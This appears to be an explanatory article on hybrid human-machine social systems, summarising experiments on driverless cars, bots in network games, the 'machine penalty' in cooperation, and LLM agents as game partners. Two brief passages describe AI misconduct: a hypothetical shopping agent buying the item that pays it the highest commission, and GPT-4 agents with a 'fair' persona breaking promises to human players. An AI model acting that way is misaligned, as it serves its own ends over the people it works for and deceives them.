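# Hybrid human-machine social systems: the study of mixed populations of people and autonomous agents

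## What is a hybrid human-machine social system?

A hybrid human-machine social system is a group, network or market in which people and autonomous agents act on and react to one another. An agent here is software or a robot that acts without step-by-step human instruction, from a short trading script to a driverless car. Stock exchanges, Wikipedia, discussion forums and city streets all have such mixed populations. Since about 2019, a loose group of computer scientists, sociologists and economists has studied these populations as single systems. Their central claim is that nobody can deduce how the whole system will behave from how people or machines behave on their own.

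### A road with two kinds of driver

Streets where human drivers meet driverless cars are the most familiar example. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was sending cars to 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and the cars kept running into situations they were not prepared to handle. When a person and a driverless car meet at a junction, the person guesses whether the car will give way while the car's software estimates what the person will do. Together, thousands of these encounters produce a city's travel times, jams and crash rate. These are collective outcomes, meaning properties of the group rather than of any single member.

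Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested how one machine can affect such an outcome. They put about twenty human-driven cars on a circular track. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the drivers' only instruction was to keep a safe distance. Though the track had no obstacles, small differences in driving soon grew into a wave of braking that travelled around it and repeatedly brought cars to a full stop. The experimenters then switched one car to autonomous control. Its rule, according to *Impact of Disturbances on Mixed Traffic Control with Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), was to slow the traffic down before accelerating to the target speed. The wave died away, then returned when the human driver took over again.

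So fewer than one car in twenty changed the motion of all the rest. Someone who had watched only the human drivers would have predicted a jam, and someone who had watched only the autonomous car, on an empty track, would have seen a vehicle with an odd habit of slowing down. The smooth flow is emergent, meaning that nobody can infer it from each member's behaviour alone. Control theorists had still predicted the smoothing before anyone tried it, because their mathematical model of the traffic described how each car responds to the others. The central claim is therefore most plausible if it means that knowing the parts separately is not enough to predict the whole, although knowing the parts and the links between them sometimes is.

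People change their habits on an open road, an effect that short runs on a test track mostly leave out. As driverless cars become more common, human drivers may follow them at different distances or accept different gaps when they merge. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of simulation methods, finds that few models include this. Most either give every vehicle human-like behaviour or plan the driverless car's actions and ignore how the people around it adapt. There are also no large datasets that follow drivers over time as the share of driverless cars rises. The population's composition is this share together with the kinds of machine that make it up.

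### Machines as a class of actors

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), published in *Nature*, named this kind of research and set out a plan for it. The paper, written by 23 researchers including computer scientists, economists, biologists and political scientists, proposed that scientists study intelligent machines as "a new class of actors", much as ethologists study animals.

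Rahwan and colleagues complained that the people who study algorithms are mostly the people who build them. Builders test whether a system does its job, such as whether a face recogniser identifies faces correctly or a car copes with rain. These tests reveal little about what happens once the system interacts with customers, rivals and other algorithms. Reading the code often doesn't help either, because companies keep it secret and even an open model can be too complex for anyone to predict its output from its structure. An outside researcher can often see only the system's inputs and outputs, which is roughly the position of a biologist watching a bird. Rahwan and colleagues therefore wanted to borrow methods from the behavioural sciences: randomised experiments, statistics on whole populations, and careful causal inference from observation.

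Rahwan and colleagues divided the subject by scale. At the individual scale, a researcher might study whether a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending misbehaves on data unlike its training data. The collective scale covers groups of machines, such as trading algorithms that respond to each other faster than any human trader could. The hybrid scale covers people and machines together, and one of its open questions is how traffic would change on streets with large numbers of both driverless and human-driven cars. They organized the questions at every scale using a scheme from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen. They did not mean to settle whether machines have minds or deserve blame by calling them actors, just as someone can study when dogs bite while holding the owners responsible.

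### Many machines at once

Rahwan and colleagues treated the hybrid system as one of three scales. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) devoted a whole review to it, *Human-machine social systems*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published as *A new sociology of humans and machines*. They assume that people and machines form a single social system, and they stress that it contains multiple people and multiple machines. A good deal of earlier research had treated technology as one thing that people use, or had paired one person with one computer. In a market where rival firms each run a pricing algorithm, the algorithms also respond to one another, and customers and human managers respond to the results. Similarly, driverless cars that learned from human driving may cause traffic jams when they meet each other. Tsvetkova and colleagues sort the resulting changes into first-, second- and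 third-order effects, according to how indirectly the machines cause them.

The review's abstract states that collective outcomes cannot be deduced from human or machine behaviour alone, but the body states only that they cannot "necessarily" be deduced. The weaker version is easier to defend, since in some mixed groups the machines may be so few, or so like people, that studying the people would be enough. It also leaves each case to be settled by evidence.

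They limit the review to machines that are multiple, autonomous and social. A machine is social, on their definition, if its behaviour influences other actors and other actors influence it in turn. High-frequency trading algorithms qualify, and so do the bots that repair Wikipedia pages, the moderation bots on Reddit, fake accounts on Twitter and robots in warehouses. ("Bot" here means a simple agent that follows rules.) Four things they leave out:

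- recommender systems, along with web crawlers, smart electricity grids and traffic lights, which they regard as background infrastructure;
- botnets, in which one operator coordinates many accounts;
- "cyborgs", meaning bots with human assistance and people with bot assistance;
- the engineering literature on mixed traffic flow.

The review excludes these cases on the grounds that other authors have covered them at length, so the boundary is partly one of convenience. Leaving out botnets and cyborgs fits the definition well enough, because a botnet's accounts lack independence and a cyborg lacks full autonomy. Excluding recommender systems is more awkward, because a recommender system learns from what viewers click and changes what they click next, which looks a lot like influence in both directions. Excluding traffic is stranger still, because the same review lists traffic with autonomous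 vehicles as an example of a human-machine system and calls for more field research on it.

### Games and networks

Tsvetkova and colleagues group the situations where people and machines interact into competition, coordination, cooperation, contagion (the spread of information or behaviour) and collective decision-making. Researchers model several of these with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

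In a coordination game, players do best by matching one another, or sometimes by differing in the right way. For example, when two drivers meet on a narrow road, they pass safely and each score 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Otherwise, each scores 0. Both keeping left and both keeping right are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver can gain by changing only their own choice. The payoffs are the same in both equilibria, so they don't determine which one a population settles on. A population has a convention when its members follow one of these equilibria because everyone else does.

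A social dilemma is a situation in which the choice that is best for each member is bad for the group. The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. Each of *n* players starts with *e* coins and puts some number *c* into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *r*, a number larger than 1 and smaller than *n*, and divides it equally, so that a player ends with

*e* − *c* + (*r*/*n*) × (everyone's contributions added together).

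Suppose four players have 10 coins each and the multiplier is 2. Each finishes with 20 coins if everyone gives everything, and with 10 if nobody gives. But a player who gives nothing while the other three give everything finishes with 25, because each coin a player contributes returns only half a coin to that player. The only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, which leaves everyone worse off than full cooperation would. Real people often contribute anyway, out of fairness or in the hope that others will reciprocate, so the equilibrium is a baseline but a poor forecast of what a group will do.

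What a machine could contribute depends on whether the group faces a coordination problem or a social dilemma. A group stuck in a worse equilibrium of a coordination problem may need only a push to a better one, because every member then has a selfish reason to stay there. In a social dilemma, members are still tempted to defect after the push.

A network is the pattern of links that determines who interacts with whom. A rumour usually travels further if it starts with someone half the village knows than if it starts with a hermit. Likewise, a bot's effect depends on its position in the network as well as its behaviour. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a synthesis of network research, places all-human and all-AI networks at opposite ends of one framework, with hybrid networks in between. On that view, the older sciences of human groups and of multi-agent software study special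 cases, and it is an open question which of their findings also hold for hybrid networks.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that people and machines form one system is much older than current AI. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) trace it to research on socio-technical systems, which as early as 1951 explained the results of work by how people and equipment were organised together. Actor-network theory, which the sociologist Bruno Latour helped to develop, went further and described social order as the product of networks of human and non-human actors. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people are polite to computers and return their favours, even though they know they are dealing with computers. This line of work is called "computers are social actors". Writers about the web used the phrase "social machines" for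 systems in which people and software carry out a process together.

None of these traditions quite studied mixed populations of people and autonomous agents. Nass's experiments typically paired a person with a computer. Actor-network theory did consider networks of people and machines, but *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) argues that much of this line of work stayed theoretical and should now guide experiments. The paper also criticizes newer research for focusing mostly on how machines influence people and too little on how machines interact with each other.

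Most of the program is now based at three institutions. In 2019 Rahwan moved from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Berlin, where he took charge of a new Center for Humans and Machines within the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The center held its latest Machine+Behavior conference in May 2026. Yasseri leads the Centre for Sociology of Humans and Machines (SOHAM), which Trinity College Dublin and TU Dublin opened together in April 2025 (Trinity College Dublin, *SOHAM Inaugural Workshop April 1st*, 2025). He holds a chair named after Workday, a business-software company that also supports his research. Tsvetkova directs HUMANET at the London School of Economics, with a European Research Council grant of €2 million for 2025 to 2030. CORDIS's *Human-machine interdependence in social systems*, the European Union's record of the project, describes a plan to combine virtual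 laboratory experiments, simulations and field interventions in online communities, including a discussion site and a crowdfunding platform.

The researchers in this field form a small group. Tobias Werner, another of the 2024 review's four authors, worked at the Berlin centre when he co-wrote it. But much of their evidence comes from outside the group, from financial economics, robotics and network science.

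### What the 2026 chapter changes

The October 2026 chapter by Yasseri and colleagues broadens the field by counting recommender systems and decision-support systems as artificial agents, because their outputs elicit human responses. This brings in the algorithms that most people deal with every day. It also stretches the word "agent" to cover software that only offers advice, and findings about such software may not apply to machines that act for themselves.

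They also adopt the vocabulary of hybrid intelligence, a research area that tries to combine human and artificial abilities so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. In their view, whether a given combination succeeds must be found out case by case. They discuss organisations much more than the 2024 review did. Suppose two offices use the same AI system to recommend how to share out work. In one, staff can question the recommendation and a manager decides. In the other, the system has much more authority, because its recommendation becomes the default and employees must justify any departure from it.

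In 2024 Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote that most algorithms in existing human-machine systems were fairly simple. Many newer ones are LLM agents, which choose what to do using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage and then trained further to follow instructions. For example, an LLM agent might read a shopper's request, compare the shops and place the order. Yasseri and colleagues report experiments in which populations of only LLM agents form their own conventions, but they treat the results as hypotheses about mixed populations, which researchers still have to study directly.

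Safety researchers mostly ask whether an agent of this kind is aligned, meaning that it does what the people it serves intend. The shopping assistant would be misaligned if it bought the pair of shoes that pays the highest commission instead of the pair the shopper wanted. Alignment in this sense describes one agent at a time, and the drivers on the circular track formed a jam even though each was doing roughly what the experimenters had asked.

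## How does the framework explain what a mixed population does?

To explain a jam like the one on the circular track, a researcher has to know why each driver or car behaves as it does and how they change one another's behaviour. Rahwan and colleagues offer four questions for explaining a machine's behaviour. Tsvetkova and colleagues sort the effects of machines into three orders to trace how that behaviour spreads through a population.

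### Four questions about a trading algorithm

Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, thought a behaviour needs four explanations. Mechanism is what triggers and produces the behaviour. Development is how the individual acquired it. Function is what it does for the animal's survival and reproduction, which helps to explain why it persists. Evolution is how it descended from earlier forms. A bird sings both because it learned to and because its ancestors sang, and the two explanations are compatible.

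Rahwan and colleagues ask the same questions about machines. In a program that buys and sells shares, the mechanism may be a simple rule that triggers a sale, as in early trading software, or a calculation of which trade has the highest expected profit. The program's development includes its programmers' design choices, its training data and sometimes its own experience. For example, a program that learns by trial and error to maximise long-term profit can develop peculiar short-term behaviour because of how the market responded to its earlier trades.

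The function of a machine's behaviour is what it does for the people and institutions that use the machine. A profitable trading strategy spreads because developers take it to new employers, or because rivals work out what it does and copy it. So a strategy can become common by making money for its owners even if it makes the market less stable. Evolution covers the history that constrains the program. Engineers reuse old components, and a trading program built on a neural network carries over assumptions from research that first succeeded in other fields. Those assumptions alone may lead it to use some features of the data and ignore others.

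The biological analogy is weakest on inheritance. An animal inherits its genes from its parents, but a company can copy a change to every machine it runs in a single update. Patents or privacy laws can also stop a useful trait from spreading. Algorithms also have designers with goals. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge these differences and note that computer scientists have learned much more about mechanism and development than about function and evolution.

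Researchers can ask each of the framework's questions at the individual, collective and hybrid scales, and the answers differ. For mechanism in a financial market, the individual-scale question is what makes a trading program sell. The collective-scale question is how one program's sale sets off another's, which matters because high-frequency trading algorithms tend to react alike to the same public news, as Tsvetkova and colleagues report. The hybrid-scale question is how the programs and human traders affect each other. In some laboratory markets, people trade more rationally when algorithms are present, and price bubbles shrink.

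### Three orders of effect

Suppose driverless cars leave longer gaps than human drivers do. Travel times will change even if no human driver notices anything unusual. This is a first-order effect, because the machines act differently from the people they replaced. If drivers learn to recognise the cars and cut in front of them, expecting them to yield, that is a second-order effect, because people are treating machines differently from how they treat each other. Tsvetkova and colleagues also count interactions between machines as second-order, such as when two driverless cars each wait for the other to go. A third-order effect would occur if drivers used to cutting in began doing it to other people too.

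An experimenter can separate these effects by running the same task with three kinds of group: people only, people with covert agents, and people with the same agents labeled as machines. People take the covert agents for human, so any difference between the first two groups comes from how the agents act. Any further difference in the third group comes from people knowing what the agents are. To see third-order effects, the experimenter has to measure how people behave toward one another, either elsewhere in the same network or in a later meeting.

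The separation is not perfect. People respond to odd behaviour even when they think it comes from a person, and those responses can spread. Covert agents may also meet each other. Comparing an all-human group with one that includes covert agents therefore measures the total effect of the agents' conduct, including knock-on effects. Finding out how much of that effect is first-order requires examining individual links.

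Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, isolated a third-order effect by giving each participant a second partner. The 4,171 participants first played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Some believed that their partner was a bot and others that it was a person, but every partner was a program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or copied the participant's previous move (tit for tat). Everyone then played with a new, human partner.

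People who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the next person, whichever strategy the program had used. In the first of two experiments, their odds of cooperating were about half those of other participants. But they also doubted more often that the new partner was real, which could explain the result. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people without regard to whom they had met before. The difference in suspicion disappeared, but the odds of cooperating were still about a quarter lower. The program's strategy also had an effect, as people who had faced tit for tat cooperated more with the next partner, at least for several rounds. A bot can thus affect how two people treat each other through both its label and its behavior.

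### The network colouring game

*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) reports the best-known test of how a few bots change a human group. Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people online and placed them in 230 networks of 20 positions each. A few positions had many neighbours and most had few. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could change at any time. The group won when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, had five minutes, and earned a larger bonus the sooner the group won, so nobody had a reason to work against the group.

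Some groups still failed, because a network can get stuck. For example, two neighbours, Ann and Bob, might both be green when each also has one orange and one purple neighbour and nobody else has a conflict. Neither gains by switching, since orange or purple would only swap one conflict for another, and the others see no problem to fix. Somebody has to make a move that looks pointless or even harmful from their own position. Of the 30 all-human groups, 20 solved the puzzle in time, and the median time was 232.4 seconds, with failures counted as 300.

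In most of the other groups, three covert bots took the place of three people. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot checked its neighbours and switched to the colour least common among them if it didn't already have it. Some bots also made random choices, either 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis put the bots in the positions with the most neighbours (the centre), in those with the fewest (the edge) or in random positions. They ran 20 groups for each combination. Shirado and Christakis's supplementary information gives the results for all nine:

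| Bots' position | No random choices | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 12 solved, 170.6 s | 17 solved, 103.1 s | 10 solved, 298.1 s |
| Edge | 10 solved, 267.2 s | 13 solved, 159.3 s | 14 solved, 70.6 s |
| Random | 9 solved, 300.0 s | 11 solved, 269.1 s | 10 solved, 297.3 s |

Central bots with 10% randomness cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%. They did about as well as three positions that the experimenters fixed in advance at colours from a known solution, although the bots had information only about their own neighbours. They helped most on networks with few possible solutions.

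This was the only one of the nine combinations that differed significantly from the all-human groups (P = 0.015). With nine comparisons and 20 groups in each cell, that is decent but not overwhelming evidence. Groups with very random bots at the edge had the lowest median in the table. Twelve of them finished within 90 seconds but six never finished, and their overall difference from the all-human groups could easily be chance.

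Central bots with 10% randomness also shortened stuck conflicts between people who had no bot as a neighbour. Suppose Ann and Bob are stuck in a conflict and neither is next to a bot, but Ann's orange neighbour, Cara, is. When the bot randomly turns orange, Cara has a conflict with it and switches to purple. Ann's other neighbours are now green and purple, so she can take orange, which ends her conflict with Bob.

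People's habits changed as well. In groups without bots, players made a choice that increased their own conflicts at about 4% of opportunities. Bots with 10% randomness made people at the centre of the network more erratic and people at the edge steadier. Bots that never chose randomly made people more rigid, so conflicts lasted longer, while bots with 30% randomness unsettled the whole network. Shirado and Christakis describe the bots as teaching people, but players may also have made more odd choices because the colours nearby kept changing.

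Since the players did not know about the bots, this third-order effect came from the bots' conduct alone. The three orders therefore need not occur in sequence, since people can treat one another differently without first treating machines differently. To look for second-order effects, Shirado and Christakis ran 20 more groups in which players could see which neighbours were bots. These groups took 153.4 seconds, compared with 103.1 when players did not know about the bots, but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that the bots help just as much when people know about them, though with so few groups, a real slowdown of that size could go undetected.

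Players were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots behaved more randomly. They preferred the bots that never chose at random to the ones that helped the group most, so a company that tuned its bots on user ratings would have picked bots that did not help the group significantly.

### Five situations

The colouring game is a coordination problem. Tsvetkova and colleagues find different patterns in each of their five situations:

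- In competition, actors pursue a goal they can't share, and trading algorithms can correct wrong prices while pricing algorithms can push prices up.
- In coordination, a little randomness can free a group that is stuck.
- In cooperation, where the problem is a social dilemma, generous bots sometimes encourage giving.
- In contagion, bots with little direct influence can still start large cascades.
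- In collective decisions, a group pools its judgements, and machines can add ideas that people would not have had, though people may not adopt them.

The sorting is useful because, as *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* warns, a finding that is well established for one of these problems may be untested for another. Suri and Watts's 2011 paper on public goods games, described below, explains why coordination and cooperation differ. In a coordination game, a change can travel along a chain of neighbours as each adjusts to the last, but in a social dilemma it may stop at once. Suppose a bot that always gives everything replaces one player in the earlier public goods example, where each player has 10 coins and the multiplier is 2. Each person receives 5 extra coins from the bot's contribution whatever they do, so the temptation to give nothing is as strong as before. The bot can raise other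 people's contributions only if they want to return its generosity.

### Bots that always cooperate

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found that people return cooperation, up to a point. They arranged 24 players in networks where each player had five neighbours and saw what each of them gave over ten rounds. In some groups, four covert programs gave their full 10 points every time. When the programs were spread out so that nearly every person had one as a neighbour, people gave more than in all-human groups. When the programs always gave nothing, people gave less.

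The effect got weaker when Suri and Watts put the generous programs side by side. People with two of them as neighbours gave more than people with none but less than people with one, apparently because so much generosity tempted them to take advantage of it. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the figure for one generous neighbour came from an earlier series of games. The generosity also did not spread. People two steps away from a program gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human groups, the opposite of the cascade in the colouring game.

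Later experiments found a smaller effect. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, gave each of 16 people one covert bot as a neighbour, alongside about four human neighbours. This is close to the proportion that worked for Suri and Watts. In each of 30 rounds, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents. In groups without bots, the share of people who cooperated fell from 65.1% to 36.4%. Adding bots that always cooperated, or bots that played tit for tat, did not materially change the decline.

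The game also let people change their neighbours, and Shirado and Christakis found that generous bots could raise cooperation by helping them do so. When bots offered people the chance to cut ties with defectors, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. Other bots tried to win defectors over by offering them new ties to cooperators, and cooperation fell from 69.9% to 31.7%. All these bots cooperated in every round, so the opposite results came from the tie changes they offered. Bots that offered ties at random kept cooperation steady, which suggests that extra chances to change partners helped somewhat in themselves.

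Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) report the most recent null result in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. In their experiment, 236 people played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Depending on the group, the bot gave all of its 100 tokens, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. People's contributions did not differ significantly between the three strategies. The regression controlled for what the other members gave in the previous round, which could have hidden an effect because that is the main way a generous bot could influence people. But the raw averages also overlapped, starting at about 40 to 50 tokens and falling to about 30 to 40. With roughly 80 people per strategy, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

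Players in this experiment saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell that one member was giving everything, whereas players in Suri and Watts's game could. This may well explain the difference in results, but the experiments also differed in group size and payoffs. The 2020 experiment shows that visibility isn't enough, because its players saw their neighbours' choices. It ran for three times as many rounds as the 2011 one, offered a yes-or-no choice instead of a sliding scale, and let people change neighbours. Any of these differences could matter, and comparing the papers can't show which does.

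Simulations suggest that how people learn matters too. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024) found that always-cooperating bots increase cooperation when simulated players only weakly imitate those who earn more. When players closely copy the highest earners, the bots make no difference in a population where anyone can meet anyone, and can reduce cooperation in a population with fixed neighbours. This is probably because a defector next to a cooperating bot earns a lot, so the neighbours copy the defector.

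### No formula from composition to outcome

Researchers can use the four questions and the three orders to decide what to look for, and the five situations to decide which results to compare. The framework does not include a quantitative theory that predicts a population's behaviour from its composition. Tsvetkova and colleagues call for a modelling framework that would specify how people and bots differ in their goals, information and learning. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, published two years later, still finds no formal account of how differences between individuals produce group behaviour.

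The mix of people and machines cannot by itself explain what a population does. In the colouring game, groups of 17 people and three bots with 10% randomness solved 17 of 20 puzzles when the bots were at the centre of the network, 13 when they were at the edge and 11 when they were placed at random. A theory would therefore need to include the network, what members can see and whether they can change partners. Gächter, an economist who wrote a commentary on the experiment, suggested using the same approach to find which bot positions and how much randomness would work in other networks. That would require a new set of experiments for each kind of network.

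Researchers also cannot safely fill the gaps between existing results by assuming a straight line. At the centre of the network, raising randomness from zero to 10% increased the number of solved puzzles from 12 to 17, but raising it to 30% reduced the number to 10. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) studied a game in which a group risks a shared loss if it contributes too little. Groups cooperated more when people handed their decisions to artificial agents, but the gain was smaller when people and agents played together. A predictive theory would give the size of that gain for any mix of people and agents before the experiment was run.

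## What do people do differently when machines are present?

The bots in the colouring game changed people's habits although nobody knew they were there. When people know they are dealing with a machine, they usually cooperate less than they would with a person. Researchers call this second-order effect the machine penalty, and many experiments have found it. Fewer have looked for third-order effects, where machines change how people treat each other.

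### The same partner under two labels

Measuring the penalty requires separating what a partner does from what people think it is. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues did this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). They recruited 698 people online, each of whom played at least 50 rounds with one partner. About half played with a person, and the rest played with S++, a learning program that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. In each group, the experimenters told some people the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite.

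People chose to cooperate 46% of the time with the program S++ and 41% of the time with another person, mainly because S++ kept cooperation steady while cooperation between two people declined. Labeling a partner a bot made no significant difference in the first round. From the second round on, people cooperated about ten percentage points less with a partner labeled a bot, regardless of what it had done so far, which eliminated the program's advantage. S++ drew more cooperation than real people did when it passed as a person, but less when people knew it was a program. In that case, it caught up late in the game only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

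Telling people they were playing a bot also changed how the bot played. S++ starts with a target payoff equal to the payoff for mutual cooperation and lowers it when its results fall short. As the target drops, S++ becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. People defected more when they knew they were playing a bot, so the target fell further. An agent tested only on people who think it is human may therefore look more cooperative than it will be once people know it is a bot.

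Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried a remedy. They told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These people behaved much like those who had not received the advice.

### Why people hold back

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they feel free to take advantage of a machine they expect to cooperate. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested both explanations with games that each participant played only once, so that nobody had a reputation to protect. They told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was an AI system being developed to reason like humans. The AI's choices imitated those of real players.

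In their Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Chicken is like two drivers heading for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In Stag Hunt, cooperating earns the most if the partner cooperates too, but nothing if the partner doesn't.

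| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectation was significant. The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from the second player in the Trust game, who already knows that the first player has taken the risk, so distrust cannot explain why only 34% returned the AI's cooperation. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are smaller and statistically weaker, but they remained among players who expected their partner to cooperate. The gap was not significant in Stag Hunt, where a player loses points by defecting against a cooperator,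 so it seems unlikely that people just wanted to beat the machine. Participants also reported guilt about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI.

Ophelia Deroy, the senior author, said in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release from her university in Munich, that driverless cars will cause traffic jams if nobody lets them merge. A group can also lose the benefit of cooperative machines when people leave the work to them. *The art of compensation* describes an experiment in which three of the six members of each mixed group were AI agents that had succeeded at avoiding a shared loss in earlier groups. The mixed groups avoided the loss no more often than all-human groups, but the people in them received higher payoffs.

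The willingness to exploit machines may not be universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. The participants cooperated as much with AI as with people and felt much the same about exploiting either, although the researchers had predicted that people in Japan would exploit AI too. Some writers trace Japanese attitudes to a religious tradition in which objects can have souls, but surveys don't consistently find that Japanese people like robots more than Westerners do. The American half of the comparison reuses the 2021 data, so the paper doesn't retest the American result.

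### Language models as partners

The machines in these experiments could not talk, and cheating them did not take money from anyone. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) changed the second condition in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant. That participant still received the payoff, so anyone who exploited ChatGPT took money from a person.

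People cooperated less when ChatGPT made their partner's decision, even though the partner was still a person affected by the outcome. The share who trusted their partner in a trust game fell from 74% to 62%, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%. A lack of victims therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Exploitation cannot be either, because the share choosing the most common option also fell, from 69% to 60%, in a pure coordination game, where there is nothing to exploit. In Stag Hunt, cooperation fell by six percentage points, the same gap that Karpus and colleagues found in 2021 but could not distinguish from chance with about 200 people. Some of the decline probably comes from uncertainty about what a machine will do.

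LLM agents can also negotiate before they choose. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every time, and the two exchanged messages before choosing. Some students played with other students and some with agents built on GPT-4. The prompts gave each agent one of three personas. The cooperative persona aimed to help its partner, the selfish one to maximise its own score, and the fair one to balance both interests with a slight preference for its own.

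When partners were labelled as machines, students cooperated about as much with the fair agents as with other students. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish agents and, more surprisingly, with the cooperative ones, which consistently kept their promises. The fair agents sometimes broke promises, mostly out of caution or to avoid an unequal result. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond best to partners who will cooperate but can also withdraw. This fits the Trust game results, in which people took advantage of a partner who could not respond.

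Cooperation rates were equal, but a penalty remained because students agreed to cooperate more often with fair agents than with one another and then broke those agreements more often. The agents' occasional promise-breaking was also only correlated with cooperation, since the three personas differed in other ways. A designer who used promise-breaking to increase cooperation would be building an agent that sometimes lies to people.

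### Does the penalty fade?

Experience has not removed the penalty so far. In the 2019 experiment, the effect of the label did not shrink significantly over 50 rounds. Harrell and Traeger found that when partners always cooperated, people cooperated less with supposed bots than with supposed people, and this gap grew over the first ten rounds. When partners always defected, people became more willing over the same rounds to cooperate with a supposed bot than with a supposed person, perhaps because they hoped to coax the bot into cooperating. Dvorak and colleagues found that the loss was not significantly smaller among people who had used ChatGPT before, though it was smaller among older participants and those who thought AI trustworthy. Letting participants adjust ChatGPT to their own preferences did not reduce the loss either.

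Rewards and punishments look more promising. Yasseri and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Makovi and colleagues in which both reduced the bias against partners assumed to be machines. But S++ already punished defectors by defecting in return, and the label still mattered. An explicit system of sanctions may therefore be needed, though nobody has compared the two approaches directly. None of these experiments followed people through months of daily contact with agents, so habits could still change slowly.

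### Give-and-take between two drivers

Machines can also change how two people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested this with small robot cars that people drove over the internet. Two players started at opposite ends of a single road, and each earned more the sooner they reached the other end. A player could leave the road to let the other pass, but this cut the car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

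Cars either braked automatically before an obstacle, swerved automatically at the last moment, did both, or did neither. Automatic braking gives drivers more time to settle who yields, while automatic steering removes the need to settle it. Suppose a clear run is worth 10 points and swerving loses 4. Without assistance, players who crash head-on get nothing, and players who take turns average 8 each. With automatic steering, both can drive straight at each other, let the cars swerve at the last moment and get, say, 7. Each player now does best by going straight whatever the other does, although both would score higher by taking turns.

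In half the pairs, players could also send "Go ahead" and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which pairs took turns. Each figure is based on 15 pairs.

| Assistance | Took turns, no messages | Took turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, braking assistance also raised the share of rounds in which one driver yielded from 34.6% to 48.6%. With steering assistance, the share was 4.7%. Drivers sped up, rarely used the messages, and passed each other so quickly that they often missed the ones they were sent.

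Drivers with steering assistance reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner than unassisted drivers and earned more, even compared with pairs who successfully took turns. They also avoided most crashes. Steering assistance may therefore have made turn-taking unnecessary, but this does not easily explain what happened when cars had both kinds of assistance. In those cars, the automatic stop and slow swerve made going straight more costly than yielding. Pairs could earn the most by taking turns, but they still seldom did.

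The change also outlasted the assistance. Shirado and colleagues switched off the steering assistance after five rounds for 15 more pairs and told both players. These pairs kept yielding about as rarely as pairs who still had it. When another 15 pairs gained the assistance halfway through, they soon stopped giving way. With so few pairs and only five rounds after the switch, the experiment can show that give-and-take is slow to return, but not whether the effect would last a day.

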